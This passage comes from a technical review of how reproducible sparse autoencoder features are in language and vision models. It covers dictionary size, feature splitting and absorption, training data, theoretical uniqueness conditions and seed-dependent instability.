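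Liu also found that the similarity score can be misleadingly high partway through training. Restarting dead latents during training raised it to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the score for runs without restarts.

Someone comparing SAEs from two language models may miss that both are under-trained if they check only that the SAEs reconstruct well. Under-trained SAEs would share few features even if both came from the same model.

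### How much data is enough?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measures the gap between reconstruction and reproducibility in larger models. It compares SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents that match the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. Qwen3-8B is an open model from Alibaba.

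| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The values in every row are still rising at 50 million tokens, although reconstruction had almost nothing left to gain by then. One standard test feeds the reconstruction back into the language model and measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives, with 1 meaning all of it. On Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference. So an SAE can score nearly as well as the reference on this test while strictly matching about one in fifty of its latents.

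Some of the other 98% were still related to the reference. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, and the average decoder cosine was 0.454. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* interprets this as a sign that latents become recognisable counterparts before they align closely.

Shared starting weights probably inflated the 67%, and possibly the strict match rates as well. Of the three matched pairs printed as examples, all from ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely for independently initialised dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, so the SAEs very likely started from the same random weights. One of the two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2 and unrelated descriptions, one about the word "average" and the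 other about mathematical formatting, as one would expect if the two latents started out the same and diverged during training.

The advantage of ReLU in the table is also hard to interpret because the SAEs were not equally sparse. Some of the ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had about a thousand active latents per token, against 80 or 160 for BatchTopK. The experiment also varies the amount of training data, not the seed, so its percentages measure how close a briefly trained SAE comes to a well-trained one. Two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each from different starting weights might agree more than the 50-million-token SAEs do with the reference, because both would be closer to convergence. They might also agree less, because they would not share starting weights.

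## What changes when the two autoencoders have different dictionary sizes?

Researchers who compare models using published SAEs are limited to the available dictionary sizes, which often differ. Some latents in the larger dictionary would then go unmatched even if training were perfectly reproducible, because the smaller one has too few to pair with them. The larger dictionary also tends to divide up the same activations differently.

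### The counting limit

When two SAEs have different dictionary sizes, a match rate means little unless the researcher says which SAE's latents it is a percentage of. If one SAE has 16,384 latents and the other has 65,536, one-to-one matching can form at most 16,384 pairs, which is 100% of the smaller dictionary but only 25% of the larger. If 60% of the smaller SAE's latents are matched, the same 9,830 pairs give a match rate of 60% for the smaller SAE and 15% for the larger.

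Nearest-neighbour matching has no such ceiling, because several latents can share a partner, but the result still depends on which SAE's latents are being matched. Bussmann and Leask (2024) point out in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that comparing dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents produces 768 best-match scores one way and 1,536 the other. Each latent from the smaller SAE is also compared with more candidates. The extra candidates barely raise the best-match score if they are random directions, but they can raise it more in a trained dictionary, because a larger one often contains several close variants of one feature.

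### Feature splitting

Those variants come from feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. In GPT-2 SAEs, Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents, and separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152. The weekday direction was close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

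Whether a split latent counts as matched depends on how similar the narrow directions are to one another. If $m$ unit vectors all have cosine $c$ with each other, the cosine between any of them and their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)c}{m}}$$

With seven days and $c = 0.5$, this is 0.76, which is above the usual threshold of 0.7, so all seven day latents match the weekday latent by nearest neighbour. With $c = 0.3$, it is 0.63 and none of them match. One-to-one matching pairs the weekday latent with at most one day latent.

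Splits cause a larger drop in activation correlation, which cross-model studies rely on. If the seven names are equally common but rare in the text as a whole, and the weekday latent is equally active on all of them, its correlation with the Monday latent is only about $\sqrt{1/7} \approx 0.38$. Two models that represent the days identically could therefore appear to differ because one SAE was larger.

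Splits also occur within a single dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. An SAE with 16,000 latents had separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". To detect splits, they train a classifier for "starts with L" on the best $k$ latents and count a split if adding one more latent raises its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test.

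### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active, and it also signalled the first letter. The "short" latent's decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing that component from the "short" latent eliminated most of its effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

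Training favors this arrangement because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $f_S$ and $f_{short}$ be perpendicular unit directions for "starts with S" and "short", so that the activation vector on the word "short" contains $f_S + f_{short}$. Two separate latents reconstruct this sum with activations of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing along $(f_S + f_{short})/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. In a TopK SAE, merging the two latents leaves room among the $k$ active latents for another one.

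Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a narrow feature (present 5% of the time) occurred only alongside a general feature (present 25% of the time), the latent for the general feature did not activate whenever the narrow feature was present.

Suppose we match this SAE with an ideal one that has no absorption. The two general latents have a decoder cosine of 1, but the one in this SAE is inactive on a fifth of the inputs that activate the other, and their activation correlation is 0.87. The two narrow latents are active on exactly the same inputs, but their decoder cosine is 0.71, barely enough for a match. Decoder cosine is therefore higher for the pair whose activations are less similar.

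Absorption was more common in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common in sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. They think their measure undercounts it, because it ignores cases where the general latent is weakly active or where several narrow latents absorb it together. So when two SAEs differ in size, even latents with the same apparent meaning are likely to miss different examples of it.

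### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Splitting and absorption both rearrange information that a smaller dictionary already captures. A larger dictionary could also contain features that the smaller one lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish new features from rearranged information in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2.

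SAE stitching tests a latent from a larger SAE by adding its contribution to a smaller SAE's reconstruction and measuring the change in squared error. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE missed and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, it is called a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched version counts it twice.

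Testing every combination would take too much computing, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by their highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE. Adding a latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error if that cosine was below 0.7 and tended to increase it if the cosine was above 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below 0.7 against the 768-latent SAE, and adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3.

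Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 879 (57%) had a counterpart in the smaller one. One-to-one matching could have paired at most half of them, because the smaller SAE has only 768 latents. When Leask and colleagues applied the same nearest-neighbour rule to SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart. Doubling the dictionary size was therefore enough to lower the match rate to a level that, between two models, would look like a large difference in what they had learned.

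The cut-off of 0.7 doesn't work for every model. For two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the cut-off between helpful and redundant latents was about 0.4. A cut-off of 0.7 would count many latents in the larger SAE as missing from the smaller one, even though adding them tends to make the reconstruction worse.

After adding the novel latents, Leask and colleagues swapped the rest in groups, replacing latents in the smaller SAE with similar ones from the larger SAE. This let them move step by step from one dictionary size to the next. Some groups were ordinary splits, but some latents in the larger SAE were similar to several in the smaller one, which suggests that these larger-SAE latents combine features.

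Their illustration uses three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent these with six latents and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. If colour and shape are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". This is just high enough to count as a match for either, and a slight deviation would make the latent look novel.

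### Taking latents apart

To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others.

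Leask and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each meta-SAE direction with its nearest neighbour from such an SAE, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

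The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition misses much of what distinguishes one latent from another. But it does show that an unmatched latent in a large SAE doesn't necessarily represent anything new. A model whose SAE has no Einstein latent may still represent Einstein, with its SAE using latents for scientists, fame and Germany.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. This means there is no correct dictionary size for comparing models.

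### When both dictionaries grow

Making both SAEs larger removes the counting limit but doesn't ensure that they agree. As Paulo and Belrose added latents to their Pythia-160M SAEs and kept everything else fixed, overlap between seeds fell. They write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

They doubt that absorption is the main reason, because although it increases with dictionary size, it also increases with longer training, which made their SAEs agree more. Rarity may contribute. If $k$ latents are active per token, the average latent in a dictionary of $n$ is active on $k/n$ of tokens, so quadrupling the dictionary leaves the average latent with a quarter as many examples to learn from. The experiments with a fixed dictionary size showed that rare latents match worse across seeds.

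Gerasimov and colleagues found more mixed results when they varied dictionary size. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on three layers of three models. The table compares the smallest and largest dictionaries.

| Model | Layer | Stable, 16K | Stable, 65K | Unstable, 16K | Unstable, 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
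| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine settings, though by less than two points in two of them, and rose in layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia. The unstable share rose in only five settings. In layer 7 of Pythia, it went from 9.6% at 32,768 latents to 46.8% at 65,536, but no other setting had a similar jump, so it would be unwise to generalize from it.

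The number of stable latents can rise even when their share falls. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the share dropped by 17 percentage points, but the number rose from about 11,000 to about 33,000. The number more than doubled in every setting. Some of the extra stable latents are probably splits of the same features, because nearest-neighbour matching lets several latents share a partner. Still, larger dictionaries seem to find more reproducible latents along with more unreliable ones.

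### The Llama pair

Lan and colleagues had to use SAEs with different dictionary sizes when they compared layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The library they used offered only one SAE for Llama 3, a Gated SAE with 65,536 latents. The Llama 3.1 SAE had 32,768 latents and used JumpReLU.

After filtering, they kept roughly 2,300 pairs, which is 7% of the Llama 3.1 SAE's pairs and 3.5% of the Llama 3 dictionary. Their typical comparison kept about 20% of pairs. The counting limit can't explain such a low figure, since one-to-one matching could have paired every Llama 3.1 latent. The two SAEs also differed in type as well as size, and the models differed in version and in whether they had been tuned to follow instructions. Tuning alone needn't have a large effect, since about half of the pairs remained after filtering when Lan and colleagues compared the base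 and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-1-2B, using SAEs of equal size. The Llama comparison doesn't show how much each of the other differences contributed.

Lan and colleagues tested dictionary size separately on smaller models. Within Pythia-70M, they compared SAEs with 32,000 and 16,000 latents, then SAEs with 64,000 and 32,000. They also compared Pythia-160M with Pythia-70M, using 24,000 and 16,000 latents, then 49,000 and 32,000. They saw no noticeable trend in the similarity scores.

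This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Lan and colleagues trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens. In the two Pythia-70M comparisons, 3.5% and 3.9% of pairs remained after filtering, compared with 20 to 30% for public SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens. The similarity scores also don't reflect what share of latents had a match, and Lan and colleagues did not check for splitting or absorption.

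Lan and colleagues' experiment on a one-layer model trained on children's stories shows how filtering can hide an effect of size. Before filtering, two SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained from different seeds, scored 0.84 or 0.87 on singular value canonical correlation analysis, depending on the direction of matching. Two with 16,384 latents scored 0.73 or 0.80. After pairs that responded mainly to full stops and padding were removed, all four scores were 0.94. With one pair of SAEs at each size, the gap before filtering could be chance, but it is in the direction Paulo and Belrose would predict.

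### What should be held equal?

If two models have activation vectors of different lengths, a researcher training new SAEs has to decide whether to keep the dictionary size the same. With equal sizes, no latent goes unmatched just because one dictionary is larger, and every latent has the same number of candidate matches. But the wider model may represent more features, and the same number of latents would then describe it more coarsely. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about seven per dimension in the smaller model and fewer than five in the larger.

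The alternative is to equalise this ratio, called the expansion factor. Lan and colleagues did this in their cross-model width test, with a ratio of 32 in one comparison and 64 in the other. But the dictionaries then differ in size, which limits one-to-one matching, since 16,384 latents can match at most two-thirds of 24,576. An equal ratio also doesn't make SAEs equally reproducible. Paulo and Belrose used the same expansion factor for all their models, and the overlap between seeds was still much lower for Llama 8B.

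Comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction quality can mean comparing dictionaries of very different sizes. Leask and colleagues measured how much of a model's predictive ability survives reconstruction, and found scores of 0.980 for a GPT-2 SAE with 98,304 latents and 0.983 for a Gemma-2-2B SAE with only 16,384. Matching these two one to one would leave at least five-sixths of the GPT-2 latents without a partner. SAEs with equal reconstruction quality can also differ in stability, as the comparison of SAE types on GPT-2 showed.

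Equal dictionary size is the best default for a match rate, since the rate can then at least be interpreted in both directions. Repeating the comparison at a second size would show whether the conclusion depends on the size chosen. If only SAEs of unequal size are available, the same-model baseline should compare two SAEs that differ in the same way. For the Llama pair, that would mean training a Gated SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama 3.1 and matching it with the existing JumpReLU SAE.

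Researchers can also avoid training a second dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) between the residual streams of two models and use it to transfer an SAE's weights from one to the other. Both models then share one dictionary, so its size can't differ between them. However, a dictionary learned on the smaller model has no latents for features that only the larger model represents.

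## Why do the same activations yield different features?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries for two reasons. There may be one best dictionary that training fails to reach, or many dictionaries may fit about equally well, so that the starting weights determine which one training finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if they minimise the same loss, their samples come to represent the same population of activations, training approaches the lowest possible loss, and every dictionary with that lowest loss contains the same features. SAEs that differ only in their seeds already share a loss and a data set, which leaves incomplete training and the lack of a unique best dictionary as possible explanations.

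Incomplete training explains part of the difference, since SAEs agree more when they are trained longer. But in GPT-2 about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the best dictionary may not be unique.

### A loss with many low points

A convex loss has a single valley, so training that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest value from any starting point. The SAE loss isn't convex. Swapping two latents in a trained SAE leaves the loss unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped SAEs gives the two latents the same direction, so they can't represent their two features separately. The averaged SAE will generally have a higher loss, which means the original and swapped SAEs lie in two valleys with a ridge between them.

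Training runs can end at different minima of the loss, and these minima can contain different features. Matching can't undo this difference as it can when two runs learn the same latents in a different order. If we fix which latents are active on each token, the reconstruction error is convex in the decoder for a given encoder and in the encoder for a given decoder, but not in both together, because the reconstruction multiplies one by the other. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of structure piecewise biconvex and connects it with spurious minima, points where every small change raises the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. For instance, an SAE might start with two latents near one feature and none near another, and training might never find a way to move the spare latent to the other feature without raising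 the loss along the way.

### When is the dictionary unique?

Sparsity narrows the choice of dictionary, and a strict limit on the number of active latents can leave only one possible dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011) worked out when this happens in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, and Song and colleagues apply their result to TopK SAEs.

Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and call a list of activations $f$ $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if, for all $k$-sparse $f$ and $f'$,

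$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

so two different sparse lists never produce the same vector. The difference between two such lists has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The condition therefore holds exactly when every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set, and it has to exceed $2k$.

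Now suppose that two dictionaries with $n$ directions each satisfy the condition, and that both reproduce the same data exactly with at most $k$ active latents per example. If the data include a suitable collection of

$$k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples, the theorem guarantees that the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their directions. A new seed could then only shuffle the latents.

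TopK SAEs meet the sparsity requirement by construction. For the spark condition, Song and colleagues propose checking what they call the round-trip property, which holds if decoding any $k$-sparse list into a vector and then encoding that vector returns the original list. If two different $k$-sparse lists decoded to the same vector, the encoder could return only one of them, so an SAE with this property satisfies the spark condition.

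### The test on artificial data

To test the theory, Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples, each combining three directions from a known dictionary of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 16 latents, set $k = 3$ for TopK, and measured the average cosine between the learned directions and the true ones under the best one-to-one matching. TopK scored 0.97. The standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63.

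So TopK can recover the right dictionary when conditions are close to ideal. It did so with far less data than the theorem's bound, which here is $3 \times 560^2$, or about 940,000 examples. That many examples is sufficient but may not be necessary.

The gap between the two types is harder to interpret. With only eight dimensions, two random sets of 16 directions would score roughly 0.6 on this measure, so the standard SAE had recovered very little. The data may also have put it at a disadvantage. Each feature's amount was a Gaussian random number, which is negative half the time. A ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, while the TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof can return negative values.

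### What goes wrong on real activations

On language models, the ranking reverses in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, but not in Song and colleagues' own experiments. Real activations don't meet the theorem's conditions, so it gives no reason to expect TopK to rank higher on language models.

The reconstruction isn't exact. Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK SAEs missed about 11% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. There is also no reason why every token should contain the same number of features, let alone the $k$ that the researcher picked. The formula gives more than $10^{360}$ examples for 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, which is far more data than anyone could collect. Whether the data contain a suitable collection depends on the true features, which nobody can observe. Song and colleagues accept this, and treat high similarity between seeds on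 real activations as evidence of approximate consistency rather than as a guarantee.

The true number of features is also unknown, and Song and colleagues tested dictionaries that were too large or too small. With 160 latents for 80 true features, TopK SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but 0.77 against each other. The first score counts only the best 80 pairs, while the second includes the spare latents, which can duplicate different features in each run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because no SAE could represent all the features and each run learned a different subset.

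That selection favours common features. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten equal groups, with the most common group appearing ten times as often as the rarest. The number of latents per group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as the frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest gets about two. The seed could easily determine which two of the rarest group's 80 features those latents represent. This would help explain why rare latents match worst in real SAEs.

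Another problem is that the artificial dictionaries consist of random directions, which almost always satisfy the spark condition if there are enough dimensions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every type of SAE is built on assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions limit what the SAE can detect. An SAE that does well on random directions may therefore do worse on a language model that arranges its features differently. One such arrangement makes the dictionary ambiguous even when reconstruction is perfect.

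### Several ways to divide a plane

Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so if a model represents three or more features in one plane, the spark of its dictionary is at most 3, and the condition fails for every $k$ above 1.

Suppose an SAE has three latents for such a plane. With one seed it learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and with another it learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The table shows how each dictionary reconstructs a vector of length one.

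| Angle of the vector | Seed A (0°, 120°, 240°) | Seed B (60°, 180°, 300°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 at 0° | 1.00 at 60° + 1.00 at 300° |
| 30° | 1.15 at 0° + 0.58 at 120° | 1.15 at 60° + 0.58 at 300° |
| 60° | 1.00 at 0° + 1.00 at 120° | 1.00 at 60° |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, with at most two active latents. If the vectors are spread evenly around the circle, the average L1 penalty is also the same, because one dictionary is the other rotated by 60°. But each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, so their cosine similarity is only 0.5. This is below the usual matching threshold of 0.7, so the match rate is zero.

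The example also suggests why an L1 penalty might make SAEs more reproducible. If the vectors lie only at 0°, 120° and 240°, seed A's dictionary reconstructs each with a total activation of 1, and seed B's with a total of 2, so an L1 penalty favours A. In a TopK SAE with a slot to spare, both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so they have the same loss. If slots are scarce, A is better because it uses one fewer, leaving that slot for another feature. This fits the finding that TopK SAEs become less reproducible as $k$ grows. Gerasimov and colleagues give a similar general explanation, that stronger constraints leave fewer near-equivalent solutions.

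Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these sums from several seeds. The 80 ordinary features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions less well, but their latents spanned similar subspaces across seeds, clearly more similar than random subspaces would be. The same split appeared when they changed $k$ and the dimension of the shared subspace.

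The data still contained the 20 features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted what the other latents explained, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the unstable latents were. But the method relies on knowing how many features to look for. Putting the centres into the SAE and retraining the encoder also did not improve reconstruction, so the loss apparently does little to push training toward the true directions.

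### Does this happen in GPT-2?

Evidence from real SAEs is consistent with this, but the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the decoder directions, roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread. For equally large samples, it was about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 620 for stable ones, so the unstable latents are less spread out but still cover most of the space.

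A subspace learned in one seed also captured the unstable directions in other seeds almost as well as those seeds' own subspaces did. Chance could account for much of this, at least for large subspaces, because 500 random dimensions out of 768 would capture about 65% of any direction's squared length on average.

In a second, more persuasive test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE, then applied it to an SAE from another seed. It did almost as well there, with an F1 score of around 0.7, whereas labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. So unstable latents tend to point into the same part of the space in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

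Gerasimov and colleagues use an artificial model to show that a crowded subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, and the GPT-2 results are what one would expect if crowding were common. They don't claim that crowding explains every unstable latent. A latent could also be missing because training stopped too soon, or because the dictionary had no room for a rare feature.

### Concepts that form curves

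A model may crowd many features into a few dimensions because some concepts are continuous. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that a model represents as manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces rather than single directions. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found the days of the week arranged in a cycle and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. The model seems to use these shapes, since its output probabilities changed gradually when they moved an activation gradually from one point to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday.

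An SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of latents that are all active along the whole of it and together span the dimensions it occupies, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It can also tile the shape, with each latent active on only one stretch. They call the intermediate case dilution, where many overlapping latents represent the shape together and no small group is enough.

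Researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama and, for each manifold, added latents one at a time in order of usefulness. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. For the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains the dependence on the seed, because "multiple equivalent bases or tilings can represent the same underlying geometry". One SAE might divide temperatures at 10 and 20 degrees and another at 5 and 15, with equally good results. This is like the plane example, but with a continuous range of values instead of separate features. They did not test the explanation by comparing SAEs from different seeds.

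They tested which similarity measures would correctly group nine latents from one SAE, three each for colours, days and temperature. Measures of which latents are active together did best. Decoder cosine and Pearson correlation, the usual tools for matching latents across SAEs, failed to recover the groups. Latents that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions, so a low cosine doesn't mean that two latents belong to different concepts.

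If manifolds cause most of the instability, latents for dates, colours and quantities should be unusually unstable. Neither paper has tested this prediction, but the descriptions that Gerasimov and colleagues collected for unstable latents in GPT-2 are mostly about spelling.

### What is lost with an unstable latent?

Gerasimov and colleagues used a language model to describe stable and unstable latents, and kept the descriptions that predicted well where the latent was active. The table shows how often certain words appeared in these descriptions, grouped by the latents' reappearance rate.

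| Word in the description | 0–5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

Typical unstable latents responded to words beginning with "Tro" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones responded to the phrase "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 descriptions into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy. Most of the change in descriptions occurs among the least stable latents, since those that reappear in 5 to 10% of SAEs already have noticeably different descriptions from those that reappear in less than 5%.

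A latent about spelling isn't necessarily unstable, though. About 740 stable latents in this sample had "substring" in their description, compared with about 400 unstable ones, because over six times as many latents were stable as unstable.

To see how much the latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some of them from the SAE's output and measured what got worse. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so they compared deleting $N$ stable latents with deleting $4N$ unstable ones. On average, the unstable group had about 1.6 times as many activations in total as the stable group, but fewer very strong ones.

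Deleting the $4N$ unstable latents hardly changed the explained variance, while deleting $N$ stable ones lowered it much more. The researchers found the same pattern in next-token prediction when they fed the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2. The unstable latents on which two GPT-2 SAEs differ therefore contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

Latents that recur less often across seeds do contribute something to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE out of latents that recur across seeds and trained it briefly. Some of those latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, which would be odd if those directions were useless for reconstruction. The masking test also measures average performance on ordinary web text, so a latent could matter a lot on rare inputs, such as the citations that activate the Supreme Court latent, and barely affect the result.

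### Do matched latents have the same effect?

A missing counterpart may cost little, but a counterpart that passes the cosine threshold may also be a poor substitute. Li tested this directly on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li removed one latent's contribution at some layer, ran the rest of the encoder, and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. Then Li did the same with the latent's match from another seed, which gave a change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two, summed over several hundred images:

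$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose removal has exactly half the effect, in the same direction, just passes.

Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. A match is strong if its decoder and encoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7, much like the strict rule Paulo and Belrose use for language models.

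| Setting | Latents | Active per token | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2's layer 6. Chance can't explain the passes, because no pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents or when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

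Some of the failures only mean that the test is stricter than a cosine of 0.7. Li also derives the error at the layer where the removal takes place:

$$1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens, so that $\rho = 1$, the output error can't fall below $1 - c^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. A limit of 0.5 requires a cosine of at least 0.71, which is closer to the usual threshold. At DINOv2's layer 6, 16% of pairs met that limit, not far below the 20% that were strong matches.

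The error at the layer can also substitute for the full test and requires less computation. It correctly predicted whether a pair would pass in all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 cases per setting. A rule based only on the two cosines made 57 to 86 mistakes, even after Li tuned its thresholds on a separate setting, where the best cut-off for the decoder cosine was 0.96.

Li's results also complicate the shared-subspace account. If two SAEs merely divide the same region differently, it seems that several latents of one should together be able to replace a latent of the other. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's latents to match the contribution of a single latent in the first. Of the 544 to 2,048 weak matches in each setting, at most 11 passed this way. One reason may be that a shared subspace concerns only directions, while each latent also has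 its own rule for when it is active. A weighted sum of latents with different rules may be unable to reproduce it. Two SAEs could then cover the same region and still offer different sets of removable parts.

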